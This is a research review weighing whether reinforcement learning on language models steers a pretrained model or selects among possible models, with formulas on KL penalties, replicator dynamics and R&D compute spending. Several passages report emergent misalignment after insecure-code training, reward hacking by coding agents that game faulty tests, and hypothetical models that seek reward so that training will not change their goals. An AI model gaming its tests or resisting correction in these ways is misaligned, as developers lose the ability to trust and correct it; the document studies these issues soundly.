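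Korbak and colleagues list gaps in their Bayesian account. Other researchers had found that in preference training, reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the divergence from the base model, and the account doesn't yet explain why. It also gives developers little help in choosing settings such as $\beta$.

### Choosing a character the base model can already play

The same reasoning can apply to a model's personality. To predict text well, a base model has to represent the people and fictional characters who produce it, including their beliefs and goals. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) of Anthropic argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that pretraining therefore teaches a network to simulate many characters, or personas. Post-training "elicits and refines" one of them, the Assistant, which is the character users talk to.

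Marks and colleagues use "selection" in their title to mean a choice among characters that one network can already play, not among different networks. In their account, post-training mostly changes which character the network plays and leaves its concepts largely intact, so the persona selection model is a version of the steering view.

Much of the evidence Marks and colleagues cite concerns how training on a narrow behaviour affects a model's behaviour more broadly. When researchers trained a model to write insecure code in reply to ordinary coding requests, it also began to express a wish to harm people and take over the world. Marks and colleagues explain that malicious characters are more likely to write such code than competent, honest ones, so the training moves the Assistant toward malice. When researchers repeated the training with prompts that explicitly asked for insecure code,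 the broader misbehaviour did not appear. The code was much the same, but writing it on request is not evidence of bad character.

Measurements inside networks fit this account too. Several internal features of GPT-4o become more active when training causes this kind of misbehaviour. The feature that controls it most strongly is also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. In one comparison of models before and after post-training, under 1% of the features were specific to the post-trained model. Marks and colleagues warn that current tools may find reused features more easily than new ones, which would bias this evidence towards their view. Much of the behavioural evidence comes from light fine-tuning on written examples, so it is weaker evidence about an RL run that uses more compute than pretraining.

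Marks and colleagues also discuss a stricter position, that fine-tuning is only conditioning, so the model still predicts text but with an updated estimate of who is writing it. They think this goes too far. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to continue the words of a user who says a coin flip will decide the task, with a dice problem for heads and a plan to poison a city's water for tails. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Over many variants of the test, the base model typically gave even odds, so post-training had changed the model's predictions even for text the Assistant was not writing.

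Marks and colleagues expect the persona account to hold partly because a network can reuse a character more easily than it can learn to pursue goals from scratch. But RL can also teach a network to pursue goals from scratch. Networks that started from random weights, with no human games to learn from and so no characters to draw on, have reached superhuman play in chess and Go. Marks and colleagues therefore expect this argument to weaken as post-training grows. They have the impression that the persona account predicted behaviour no worse during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but they did not measure this.

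### Reward as a shaper of habits

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that RL-trained agents do not, in general, try to get reward. RL textbooks describe an agent that acts to maximize a numerical reward. But in policy-gradient RL, the family of methods that developers use on language models, the reward is only a number used to update the weights. The update makes the computations that led to a rewarded action more likely to run again, which Turner compares to chiselling grooves into the network.

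Suppose a person presses a reward button whenever a robot puts trash in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations active at that moment, which are the ones for recognizing and moving trash. The robot may later learn that the button causes these updates, but it still has no motive to press the button itself. Its training strengthened decisions about trash, and a robot that retrained itself to press buttons would put away less trash.

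Turner argues that selecting agents with high scores need not produce agents that want high scores, because training selects just as strongly for whatever goes along with the score. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a red goal, and nothing else around it is red, training favours an agent that heads for anything red as much as one that wants the reward. Similarly, evolution selected for genetic fitness but did not produce animals that pursue genetic fitness as such. Reward hacking doesn't refute the argument, because a model that hard-codes the answers to its tests has found an unintended solution, which is different from wanting the reward signal for its own sake.

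The writer Gwern objected that reward is the target for a broad range of RL algorithms, as a forum user noted in *when is reward ever the optimization target*. Turner accepts this for AIXI, a theoretical agent defined to maximize reward, but does not think AIXI resembles real systems.

In November 2022 Turner withdrew the suggestion that reward only strengthens existing computations, because it can also create new ones. In 2025 Turner added that language models, unlike the robot, already have the concept of reward when RL begins, so RL could strengthen reward-seeking thoughts from the start. Turner now considers reward-seeking models more likely than Turner did in 2022, but still predicts that ordinary RL won't produce them on its own. The argument counts against the idea that reward fixes a model's aims, but it doesn't show any limit to how far RL can change the model, since reward can create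 new and deeply ingrained habits.

### Byrnes's "steered optimizers"

In *Mesa-Optimizers vs "Steered Optimizers"* (2020), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes uses "steering" in a different sense. He describes two ways people might build a highly intelligent AI. In a search over algorithms, an outer process runs an inner program, scores it, and changes it by gradient descent, perhaps over millions of episodes. A steered optimizer is a program that people write by hand to learn, plan and act through one continuous life, while a second system monitors it and sends rewards that give it goals. Byrnes thinks the human brain works roughly like this. For example, a person who tries a new food and finds it delicious then has the goal of eating it again.

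Such a learner has no penalty holding it near an earlier policy and no ready-made characters to choose from. It starts without concepts, so the rewards have to supply most of its goals, which is nearly the opposite of the steering view of a pretrained model. Byrnes also differs from Turner on how reward works. In Turner's account, the update strengthens whatever the agent was already doing, whereas Byrnes's learner builds a predictive model of what brings reward, adopts that as a goal and makes plans to achieve it. RL on a language model is closer to Byrnes's search over algorithms, which also alternates scored runs with gradient descent.

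### When the penalty shrinks or disappears

The main objection to the steering view comes from Korbak and colleagues' own formula. The figures of 60% and 0.015% depend on $\beta = 0.2$, and a developer can choose a smaller value.

| β | Factor by which the odds of a correct answer rise | Best policy, if the base model is right 1% of the time | Best policy, if the base model is right once in a million times |
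|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 148 | 60% | 0.015% |
| 0.1 | 22,000 | 99.6% | 2.2% |
| 0.05 | 485 million | over 99.99% | 99.8% |

When $\beta$ is 0.05, the base model's success rate hardly matters. DeepSeek set $\beta$ to 0.001 for R1-Zero. That number can't be put straight into the formula because DeepSeek's algorithm rescales the rewards, but such a weak penalty probably did little to hold back any behaviour that the model sampled often enough to learn.

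Changing the reference policy has the same effect as shrinking $\beta$. If each stretch of training reaches its optimum and the result becomes the new reference, $n$ stretches at $\beta$ produce the same policy as one stretch at $\beta/n$. With $\beta$ at 0.2, an answer that starts with a probability of one in a million rises to 0.015% after the first stretch, 2.2% after the second and 77% after the third. DeepSeek replaced R1-Zero's reference about 26 times, and explained in *DeepSeek-R1* that over thousands of steps the policy can move far from its first reference anyway. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) also reset the reference periodically to keep long runs stable.

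The base model still determines which correct solutions the trained model prefers, even when the penalty is very weak. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) shows that as $\beta$ approaches zero, the best policy approaches the distribution obtained by sampling the base model and discarding every wrong answer. If the base model gives one correct solution twice as often as another, so does this filtered model. The filtered model's divergence from the base model is $\log_2(1/p)$ bits, where $p$ is the base model's success rate. This is Yudkowsky's measure of optimization power, and it comes to 6.6 bits for a success rate of 1% and about 20 bits for one in a million.

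At exactly $\beta = 0$, the objective no longer depends on the base model, so a policy that always recites one memorized solution scores as high as the filtered model.

Dymetman also argues that real networks tend not to learn the filtered model, because memorizing a few answers is much easier than keeping all of them in the right proportions. In a toy example, a model writes three tokens from a vocabulary of three and earns a reward if the first and last match. Nine of the 27 possible sequences qualify, but Dymetman let the model see only the previous token, so it could not check the first token when writing the last. Trained with $\beta = 0.2$, it put 97% of its probability on the three sequences that repeat a single token, whereas the filtered model would have given about 49% to the other six correct sequences. With $\beta = 0.1$, it put 97% on just one of the three. This result fits neither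 view neatly, because the base model could already write every surviving answer, consistent with the steering view, but the network's limits on what it could easily represent largely determined which answers survived.

Some developers have dropped the penalty altogether. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open-source RL system, omits it on the grounds that a model learning long chains of reasoning can move far from where it started, so the restriction isn't needed. *Magistral* (2025), the report on the French company Mistral's reasoning models, gives a similar reason: the policy "diverges substantially regardless", so keeping a copy of the reference model isn't worth the compute. For such runs, the steering view needs something other than the penalty to keep the model close to where it started.

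Shenfeld and colleagues think RL stays close to the starting model because it trains on the model's own samples. They used RL to train a small language model, Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, on questions in mathematics, science and tool use, with a reward for success and no penalty for moving away from the starting model. RL left scores on unrelated benchmarks almost unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning on the same tasks lowered them. They then compared four training methods on the science questions. The two that used the model's own samples kept it closer to its starting point than the two that used answers from elsewhere, whether or not the method also learned from wrong answers. They also prove that, under certain conditions, RL with all-or-nothing rewards converges to the policy nearest its starting point among those that always succeed.

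One of those conditions is that if the model can represent two policies, it can also represent any mixture of them. Neural networks don't generally satisfy this, and neither does Dymetman's toy model, which ended on a single sequence although it could have represented a mixture of three that earned full reward and stayed closer to the base model. Shenfeld and colleagues also show only that RL moves a model less than supervised fine-tuning does, and they note that the behaviour at frontier scale remains unknown. For a task the base model almost never solves, even the nearest successful policy is far from the base model.

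The clipping rule is another possible substitute. According to *The Path Not Taken* (2025), it keeps the divergence at each update small even when $\beta$ is zero. But clipping limits only the distance from the current policy, so thousands of small steps in the same direction can take a model far from the base.

Developers can also stop training early. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) treats stopping at a chosen divergence from the pretrained model as an implicit penalty, though it says Korbak and colleagues' exact result probably does not carry over to this case. Early stopping limits divergence less as RL budgets grow, because a developer that spends ten times the compute on RL will usually train for longer.

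In at least one experiment, none of these substitutes was enough. *APO* (2025) trained models that handle both images and text, with and without the penalty. The model without it learned faster at first, but then drifted further from the reference model and began to lose earlier knowledge. Its reasoning scores fell while the penalized model's were still rising.

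## The case that reinforcement learning at scale selects among possible models

The steering view depends on a constraint that keeps the trained model close to the base model, and developers often weaken or remove that constraint in long RL runs. On the selection view, a model trained this way ends up with whatever behaviour scores best, and the base model mostly affects how long that takes.

### Training as a search over algorithms

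Some theorists count all gradient training as selection, whatever its scale. Demski puts gradient descent "solidly" on the selection side. In *Selection vs Control*, Demski responds to the objection that gradient descent only considers small changes to its current weights, like a missile correcting its course, by arguing that every other setting of the weights is still available and the algorithm just works from a shorter list. Demski does see a controller inside the search, because every evaluation uses compute and choosing what to try next is therefore a control problem.

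In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues also describe training as a search. The developer specifies an objective instead of writing the network's algorithm, and a "base optimizer", usually gradient descent, searches the possible weights for a network that scores well. Like Yudkowsky, they measure this search in bits. They assume that the number of bits is roughly proportional to the number of training steps, so more RL means more selection.

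They then ask what kind of algorithm a long search would find. Suppose training supplies $P$ bits for $N$ kinds of task, each of which needs its own policy. If training spends everything on tuned habits, each kind of task gets $P/N$ bits. Alternatively, training can spend $f(x)$ bits on building a network that does $x$ bits of searching by itself whenever it meets a task. Each task then gets

$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

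Suppose training supplies $P$ = 1,000 bits of optimization, and building a network that does 10 bits of its own searching on each task uses 100 of them. With five kinds of task, a network that relies on habits alone gets 200 bits per kind, against 190 for the searching network. With 100 kinds, the searching network gets 19 bits and the habit-based one gets 10. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with many questionable assumptions, but it shows how RL on varied tasks could favour a different kind of algorithm and not just a better-tuned version of the old one.

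But neither argument depends on RL's share of training compute. If gradient descent is selection, then so are pretraining and an RL run of 90 steps. To show that a large RL run escapes the base model's influence, proponents of the selection view need to explain what happens inside one network during RL.

### Patterns that earn reward gain influence

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) offers such an account. It analyses cognitive patterns, which are computations inside the network that affect what the model does, perhaps only in some contexts. A pattern's influence is roughly how much the model's action probabilities would change without it. As in Turner's picture of reward as a chisel, a pattern gains or loses influence through the behaviour it causes. Turner was mainly interested in what each update strengthens, whereas Mallen and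 Shlegeris ask which patterns will have the most influence at the end of training.

Suppose a coding agent earns reward for passing tests, and some of the tests are wrong. A pattern in the model that aims at correct code loses reward on those tests, while a pattern that aims at passing every test doesn't. RL therefore shifts influence towards the second pattern, although the developer wanted correct code.

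Models with different motivations can earn the maximum reward. One might seek reward for its own sake. Another might have a long-term goal, such as power, and seek reward because training would otherwise change it. A third might have many narrow aims, one for each kind of task, that together produce the same behaviour. These models act alike in training, so the reward can't separate them. On this account, RL determines a model's behaviour on its training tasks much more firmly than it determines the model's motivations.

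Mallen and Shlegeris compare their model to Bayesian inference, as Korbak and colleagues do for penalized RL, but reach a different conclusion about the prior. They think pretraining still strongly influences current models, many of which finish RL without ever trying some reward hack that would have been rewarded. They expect this influence to shrink as developers optimize harder, and eventually to disappear. Some biases would behave differently. A model that seeks reward only as a means to another goal, for example, might lose that goal through disuse and end up wanting the reward itself.

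This is a way of reasoning about training, and it doesn't include a measurement of how fast the influence of pretraining fades. In a follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, Mallen added that the selection model leaves out AI systems' reflection on their own motives, which might be the main influence on those motives.

### Going beyond human examples

If the reward, rather than the starting model, determines the result, RL should be able to produce abilities that no human example contained. Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that it can in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They think that training on human data can reach human competence but probably not much more, because new theorems and technologies aren't in the data. They argue that RL on human ratings is limited too, since a model gets no credit for a good idea that the rater fails to appreciate. They propose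 basing rewards on what happens in the environment, such as a student's exam results, a material's measured strength or whether a checking program accepts a proof.

DeepMind's AlphaProof was the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started from around 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians and generated about 100 million more through reinforcement learning. AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, and Silver and Sutton credit it with fundamentally new strategies in chess and Go that changed how people play.

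AlphaZero is the cleaner demonstration, but it is less informative about language models. It began with random weights, so it had no human starting point to move away from. Self-play also gave it an opponent of its own strength at every stage, so even as a beginner it won some games it could learn from. A language model that fails all 16 attempts at a hard problem has no success to learn from. AlphaProof is closer to the language-model case because it started from human work, but the number of proofs it generated doesn't show how different they were from the human ones. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that game-playing systems of this sort never moved from simulations with precise rewards to open-ended problems. They expect agents that learn continuously over months or years to do so, which goes well beyond current post-training.

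### The replicator equation

The selection view also has a mathematical argument, which shows how a rare behaviour can take over a policy. Suppose the model chooses among a fixed set of options, such as different ways of approaching a problem. Let $p_i$ be the share of attempts that use option $i$, and $r_i$ the average reward of those attempts. A softmax policy keeps one adjustable number $y_i$, called a logit, for each option and converts the logits into shares:

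$$p_i = \frac{e^{y_i}}{\sum_j e^{y_j}}$$

Training tries to raise the average reward, $\bar r = \sum_i p_i r_i$. Ordinary gradient ascent measures the length of a step by how far it moves the logits, whereas natural gradient ascent measures it by how much it changes the shares. As Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, show, the natural gradient simply raises each logit at a rate equal to its reward, $dy_i/dt = r_i$. (Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the shares alone.) Differentiating the softmax then gives

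$$\frac{dp_i}{dt} = p_i \left( \frac{dy_i}{dt} - \sum_j p_j \frac{dy_j}{dt} \right) = p_i \, (r_i - \bar r)$$

Each option's share grows in proportion to its reward minus the average. This is the replicator equation, which evolutionary theorists use for a population of competing types, with $p_i$ as the share of type $i$ and $r_i$ as its fitness. Jaćimović (2022), in *Natural Gradient in Evolutionary Games*, proved that the match also holds for continuous traits that follow a bell-shaped distribution, and interprets the equation as a compromise between raising average fitness and preserving diversity.

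The equation has a simple solution:

$$p_i(t) = \frac{p_i(0) \, e^{r_i t}}{\sum_j p_j(0) \, e^{r_j t}}$$

If one option earns a reward of 1 and all the others earn 0, its odds grow by a factor of $e$ in each unit of training time $t$. An option that starts at 0.1% has odds of 1 to 999, so it reaches 50% after $\ln 999 \approx 6.9$ units. An option that starts at one in a million takes about 13.8. It is a thousand times rarer but takes only twice as long, because the time grows with the logarithm of the rarity. In Yudkowsky's terms, each bit takes the same amount of training, $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ units, whereas in blind sampling each bit doubles the number of attempts. The time is inversely proportional to the reward gap, so with a gap of 0.2 the same two options take about 35 and 69 units.

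This solution has the same form as Korbak and colleagues' formula for the best policy under a penalty, with $t$ in place of $1/\beta$. At $t = 5$ the odds have risen 148-fold, as they do at $\beta = 0.2$, and $t = 20$ corresponds to $\beta = 0.05$. So in this idealized setting the steering view and the selection view use the same equation. With a fixed penalty, training converges to the policy that unpenalized training passes through at $t = 1/\beta$. Without the penalty, $t$ grows for as long as the developer keeps training, and the highest-scoring option eventually takes over from any starting share above zero.

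### Why ordinary training is slower

Developers don't generally train language models with the natural gradient. Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, show that plain policy gradient multiplies each logit's update by the option's own share, so that $dy_i/dt = p_i (r_i - \bar r)$. A rare option therefore grows slowly because it is rare. With one option that earns 1 and another that earns 0, the better one's share $p$ follows

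$$\frac{dp}{dt} = 2p^2(1-p)^2$$

Solving this for the time to reach 50% gives very different numbers from the replicator equation.

| Starting share of the better option | Training units to reach 50%, natural gradient | Training units to reach 50%, plain gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2 | 6.6 |
| 0.1% | 6.9 | 506 |
| One in a million | 13.8 | 500,000 |

The units in the two columns aren't directly comparable, but the growth down each column can be compared. Under the plain gradient, an option that is a thousand times rarer takes about a thousand times as long.

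Hennes and colleagues demonstrated the effect in a guessing game where the learner tries to match an opponent who plays heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails after that. By the time of the switch, plain policy gradient had made tails so unlikely that the learner was slow to return to it. When the researchers added a third option that always lost, the learner's shortfall against the best fixed choice grew in proportion to the length of the game, while the shortfall of an algorithm equivalent to the replicator equation stayed constant.

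The algorithm that DeepSeek used for R1-Zero helps rare successes a little by dividing advantages by the standard deviation, which raises the advantage of one success among 16 attempts from 0.94 to about 3.9. But a one-in-a-million success is still almost never sampled. The natural gradient doesn't avoid this problem either, because the replicator equation assumes that every option's average reward is known, and a real run has no estimate for an option it hasn't sampled. How much this matters depends on how many rollouts a budget allows, and perhaps on the variety of tasks. A toy model in *Physics of RL* suggests that more varied training can make up for a pattern being rarer at the start.

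### Two characters in one network

Barzdukas and colleagues also tested selection in a real, though small, language model. They used supervised fine-tuning to teach Gemma 3 1B Instruct to play two characters on multiple-choice science questions, each labeled A or B. "Alice" answered questions labeled A and refused those labeled B, and "Bob" did the reverse. After fine-tuning, the model played each character about half the time.

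The researchers then ran RL on A questions only, rewarding correct answers but not the use of either name. The model became Alice almost every time. Its accuracy on A questions rose from 40% to 63%, close to the original model's 65%, while its accuracy on B questions fell from 40% to zero, although the underlying questions were the same. RL on B questions selected Bob instead. In a larger version with 20 characters, each of which answered questions with three of six labels, RL on labels A, D and F selected the one character that answered all three. Accuracy on the other labels again fell to zero.

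This is selection in a clear sense, because the reward determined which character survived, and with it refusal habits that the reward did not target. But the researchers had put all the characters into the model beforehand, and none was very rare. A supporter of the steering view could call the same result elicitation, much as Marks and colleagues describe post-training as a choice among personas. The experiment doesn't test the stronger claim that reward can bring out something almost absent at the start.

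The starting point also matters when options tie. Under the replicator equation, two options with equal rewards keep their original ratio. Under plain policy gradient, as Barzdukas and colleagues prove, the one that starts ahead pulls further ahead. Another of their experiments fits this. They labelled questions by year and trained a mixture of characters that stopped answering after 2024, 2025 or 2026, in proportions of 80, 15 and 5. RL on 2025 questions rewarded the 2025 and 2026 characters equally, since both answered them, and the 2025 character ended with 81% of the attempts. That is at least four times the share of the 2026 character, up from three times in the fine-tuning data. (The model may not have reproduced those proportions exactly, so this is only weak confirmation.)

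*Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, by the AI alignment research group Geodesic, applies the same mathematics to reward hacking. Suppose honest work solves 80% of the tasks and a hack always gets full marks. If the model is equally likely to try either at the start, it learns the hack. If the hack starts out much rarer, the model learns honest work first and appears to have settled there, but with enough further training it switches to the hack. The starting point therefore determines the outcome only if training stops before the switch, after which the reward determines it. Geodesic presents these as illustrations, not as evidence about how large models behave.

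### One lineage and no population

Natural selection works on many organisms at once, but an RL run has only one network, and each update replaces the previous version. This is a serious objection to calling a run selection if the candidates are whole networks. The usual reply is to treat the network's attempts as the candidates. *Evolution of Societies via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) refers to a known equivalence between a population and a policy. A policy that picks an option 30% of the time behaves like a population in which 30% of the members always pick it. On this reading, the 512 rollouts in one step of R1-Zero's training are a sample of organisms, and the update sets the proportions of the next generation.

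The equivalence implies that chance can outweigh fitness in RL, as it can in a small biological population. *Fruit of Preterition*, an essay on evolution and AI, gives the usual rule of thumb that selection reliably favours a type only if its fitness advantage is larger than about one divided by the population size. Similarly, in Geodesic's simulations, runs that began with two equally good options at equal shares ended in different places, depending on which option the first few samples happened to favour. The spread was narrower with larger batches and a lower learning rate. One benefit of more RL compute may therefore be more accurate selection.

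An RL run also has no recombination, the mixing of genes from two parents, but selection can work without it. The replicator equation has no recombination either, and bacteria evolve well enough while mostly copying themselves. Gradient training even avoids one drawback of asexual reproduction. If two useful mutations arise in separate bacterial lineages, the lineages compete, and one mutation may be lost. An RL update adds up the contributions of all the rollouts in one set of weights, so the network can learn from a mathematics problem and a coding problem in the same step.

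The objection that an option never sampled cannot grow is harder to answer. In the replicator equation, an option grows in proportion to its current share, so a share of zero stays at zero. A softmax never gives exactly zero, but an option that appears once in a trillion attempts might as well have a share of zero. The selection view's best answer is that the equation assumes fixed, separate options, and a language model's options are neither. Suppose a solution needs ten steps and the base model gets each one right 10% of the time. It will find the whole solution about once in ten billion attempts. If easier problems use the same steps, RL on those problems could raise the success rate for each step to 90%, and the full solution would then appear in about 35% of attempts. AlphaZero presumably reached its new strategies through intermediate ones in a similar way. The argument requires a supply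 of easier problems that lead towards the hard one, and steps that transfer between problems.

Hubinger and colleagues point out that a local search may miss an excellent algorithm if everything near it performs badly, since training needs a path along which the score rises more or less steadily. A complicated algorithm might score well only once most of its parts are in place. They think larger networks make such algorithms easier to reach, because more algorithms are available to the search. Mallen and Shlegeris raise a related problem, that a model caught a few times early in training trying a crude reward hack may never try a subtler version that would have scored higher. If such cases are common, where a run ends up depends on what the model happened to try first, as well as on the reward and the base model.

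## The case that steering within a run sits inside selection among runs

If the end point of a run depends partly on what the model happened to try first, a developer can start several runs and keep the best result. On the nested view, each run steers one model, and the real selection is the developer's choice among the resulting models. The developer tries different rewards, task sets, penalties and stopping points, compares the models and discards most of them.

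### Processes inside processes

Demski's *Selection vs Control* describes how each kind of optimization can contain the other. A chess program is a controller, since it has to play each game well and every move counts. But it picks its moves by search, scoring many candidates separately, which is selection inside control. Control also sits inside selection, because people usually find good controllers by searching for them. An engineer might train a network to steer a robot on thousands of simulated attempts, and evolution produced animals by testing genes in the real world. Some search algorithms build a model of which candidates are likely to score well, and could in principle plan their next test by searching that model.

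RL on a language model has at least three such layers. Within one attempt, a reasoning model often tries several approaches to a problem and keeps the one that works. The run adjusts the weights over millions of attempts, and the developer chooses among runs.

R1-Zero is a good test of Demski's idea that selection and control may be two ways of analysing one process. Seen from inside, its training was a search, with a score for each of 5.3 million candidates. Seen from outside, it produced one model, which then had to do well on questions that were not in the training set. Demski says that asking how well a learning algorithm's single output does in the world already amounts to viewing a selection process as control. On this reading, much of the argument over whether an RL run "is" selection comes down to which question someone is asking about it. (Demski admits to still being somewhat confused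 about the distinction.)

Searching internally is different from reliably pushing the outside world towards some state. A thermostat pushes the world this way without searching. A planner with a bad model of the world does search, but the plan that scores highest in its model may achieve nothing. An RL run also searches, but whether it produces the model the developer wanted depends on how well the reward matches the developer's aims, and the developer can learn that only by looking at the finished model.

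### Slow outer tests and fast inner learning

Gwern's *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* explains why such layers might be useful, using the example of a business whose only feedback is whether it goes bankrupt. That is one bit of information for millions or billions of decisions, so nobody could tell which decisions were good. With enough companies, good decisions would still become more common among the survivors, but very slowly. Internal measures such as daily users give much faster feedback, but a company can do well on them and still fail, whereas bankruptcy measures what actually matters. Gwern's general pattern is a slow outer test, which is hard to fool, that trains and constrains a fast inner learner, which may be misguided.

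The clearest example in AI is a DeepMind system that learned to play capture-the-flag in the video game Quake. Each of 30 agents used ordinary RL within its matches and earned internal rewards for events such as capturing a flag. An agent could earn many of these rewards and still lose, for instance by neglecting its teammates. So after each set of matches, DeepMind replaced the agents that won least with copies of those that won most, and changed the copies' internal rewards and training settings. DeepSeek made a similar adjustment by hand when it held back R1's preference rewards until late in training.

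Gwern also notes that evolution needs replication as well as variation and selection, and that a successful company can't produce a second company with the same strengths. Model weights can be copied exactly, so a developer's collection of runs meets the conditions for evolution better than the market of developers does.

The analogy is weaker at the outer test. Developers mostly choose between runs by benchmark scores, internal evaluations and user ratings. A model can do well on these for the wrong reasons more easily than a firm can avoid bankruptcy for the wrong reasons. Customers' choices are a better test, but customers see only the models the developer has already picked.

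### Why the two equations agree

Penalized RL and the replicator equation reweight the base policy in the same way when $t = 1/\beta$.

Game theorists knew this connection before anyone applied RL to large language models. *Learning in games via reinforcement and regularization* (2014) studies players who keep a running total of each option's payoff and choose among the options accordingly, subject to a penalty. With fixed rewards, option $i$ has a total of $r_i t$ after time $t$. Take the penalty to be the divergence from the starting probabilities $p(0)$. The player then maximizes

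$$t \sum_i p_i r_i - D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, p(0))$$

Dividing by $t$ doesn't change which $p$ is best, and it gives

$$\sum_i p_i r_i - \frac{1}{t} D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, p(0))$$

This is the penalized objective with $\beta = 1/t$. As $t$ increases, rewards accumulate and the same penalty matters less. *Penalty-regulated dynamics and robust learning procedures in games* (2013) already called the equivalence between the replicator equation and this kind of learning well known.

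A run can also have a penalty and a limited length at once. *Rate or Fate?* (2026), which models RL on checkable tasks with noisy rewards as a replicator process, works out what the penalty adds. With two options, let $\ell$ be the log of the odds of the better one, $\ell_0$ its starting value and $\Delta r$ the reward gap. The penalty pulls $\ell$ back in proportion to how far it has moved:

$$\frac{d\ell}{dt} = \Delta r - \beta(\ell - \ell_0), \qquad \ell(t) = \ell_0 + \frac{\Delta r}{\beta}\left(1 - e^{-\beta t}\right)$$

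The table shows how much training multiplies the odds of a correct answer if the reward gap is 1.

| Training time $t$ | No penalty | Penalty with $\beta = 0.2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 148 | 24 |
| 15 | 3.3 million | 116 |
| 50 | $5 \times 10^{21}$ | 148 |

At $t = 1$ the penalty has little effect. By $t = 15$ the penalized run is close to its ceiling of 148, while the unpenalized run has no ceiling.

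The starting point adds a fixed amount to a behaviour's log odds, and the reward adds an amount that grows with training time. Without a penalty, a behaviour that starts at 1% of attempts and earns 0.1 more reward than the alternative reaches only 2.7% after 10 units of training, so the base model seems to have determined the result. The behaviour reaches 50% after 46 units and 99% after 92, by which point the reward seems to have determined it. The steering view and the selection view could both be right, about runs of different lengths. The developer sets both $t$ and $\beta$, so the outer process determines the relative influence of the starting point and the reward.

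### Where real networks depart from the equation

The equation is an idealization that is wrong about real networks in several ways. It gives every option its own adjustable number, but a network's behaviours share weights, so an update on one question also changes the answers to others. A single $t$ also can't describe a whole run. A question that appears hundreds of times gets far more training than one that appears once, and a behaviour that is rewarded on many kinds of task may advance faster still. RL compute is therefore a poor proxy for $t$, because using ten times the compute on ten times as many unrelated tasks might leave each task's $t$ about the same.

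Sampled rewards, the slower plain gradient and memorization widen the gap further. Changing the rewards partway through a run, as Cursor did when it introduced harder tasks, matters less. The solution keeps the same form, with the reward accumulated over the run as its exponent.

So the formula is a decent guide to direction, in that longer training and weaker penalties favour the reward, but it isn't a reliable way to calculate where a particular frontier model sits.

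### What the research budget pays for

If developers select among many runs, the runs that produce released models should use less than half of their research compute. Denain and Wu found that final training runs took 9.6% of R&D compute spending at OpenAI in 2024, 22.6% at the Chinese company MiniMax and 12.3% at its competitor Z.ai. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models.

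The totals for the two Chinese companies come from documents they filed before listing in Hong Kong in January 2026. MiniMax spent $141 million on R&D compute in the year to September 2025, and Z.ai spent $216 million in the year to June 2025. Denain and Wu compared each total with the models the company released over a year that began one quarter later, since companies pay for training before a release. They converted the FLOP estimates for those models into dollars using 50,000 random draws of chip utilization and rental prices, with the prices centred on the range from $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour.

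OpenAI's total is less certain. Epoch AI took it from press reports on investor documents from September 2024, which included projections for the last quarter. The reports gave $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, doubled the research figure and got $5 billion. Its estimate for the final runs is also rough, because it could only put the training compute of o1, o3 and related models between 1% and 30% of the base model's.

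MiniMax's higher share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training cost Denain and Wu put anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to about 12%, with a 90% interval from 6.4% to 23.5%. This is an underestimate, because the total still includes the R&D spent on Hailuo. All three shares also measure spending rather than FLOP. Experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so final runs would take a larger share of the FLOP. Still, even 22.6% is a minority, and only large errors in the same direction would change that.

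These figures describe much smaller companies than today's. Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure came to almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, against $433 million in all of 2023 (Josh You, *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*). Most of its $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 went to R&D (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*), but the R&D figure doesn't separate final runs from experiments. OpenAI may have moved further towards experiments in 2025, since Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, while OpenAI's R&D compute spending rose from about $5 billion to a projected $9 billion.

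Models now do part of this search. Anthropic estimated that AI-driven research used about 12% of its AI R&D compute in one week of July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

### How many bits a choice among runs can supply

Spending most of the budget outside the final run doesn't show that selection among runs is powerful. To estimate its power, one can treat the developer as drawing $n$ candidates and keeping the one with the highest score. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) analyses this procedure for a language model's answers. Earlier papers had often used $\ln n - (n-1)/n$ as the exact divergence between the winner's distribution and the original one, but the 2024 paper proves that it is only an upper limit. Dividing the divergence by $\ln 2$ converts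 it to bits. The paper also proves that the winner beats one fresh candidate at most $n/(n+1)$ of the time.

| Candidates $n$ | Most the choice can supply, in bits | Most often the winner beats a fresh candidate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.3 | 67% |
| 10 | 2.0 | 91% |
| 100 | 5.2 | 99% |
| 1,000 | 8.5 | 99.9% |

For large $n$ these figures are about 1.4 bits below $\log_2 n$, because the winner's rank varies from one draw to the next.

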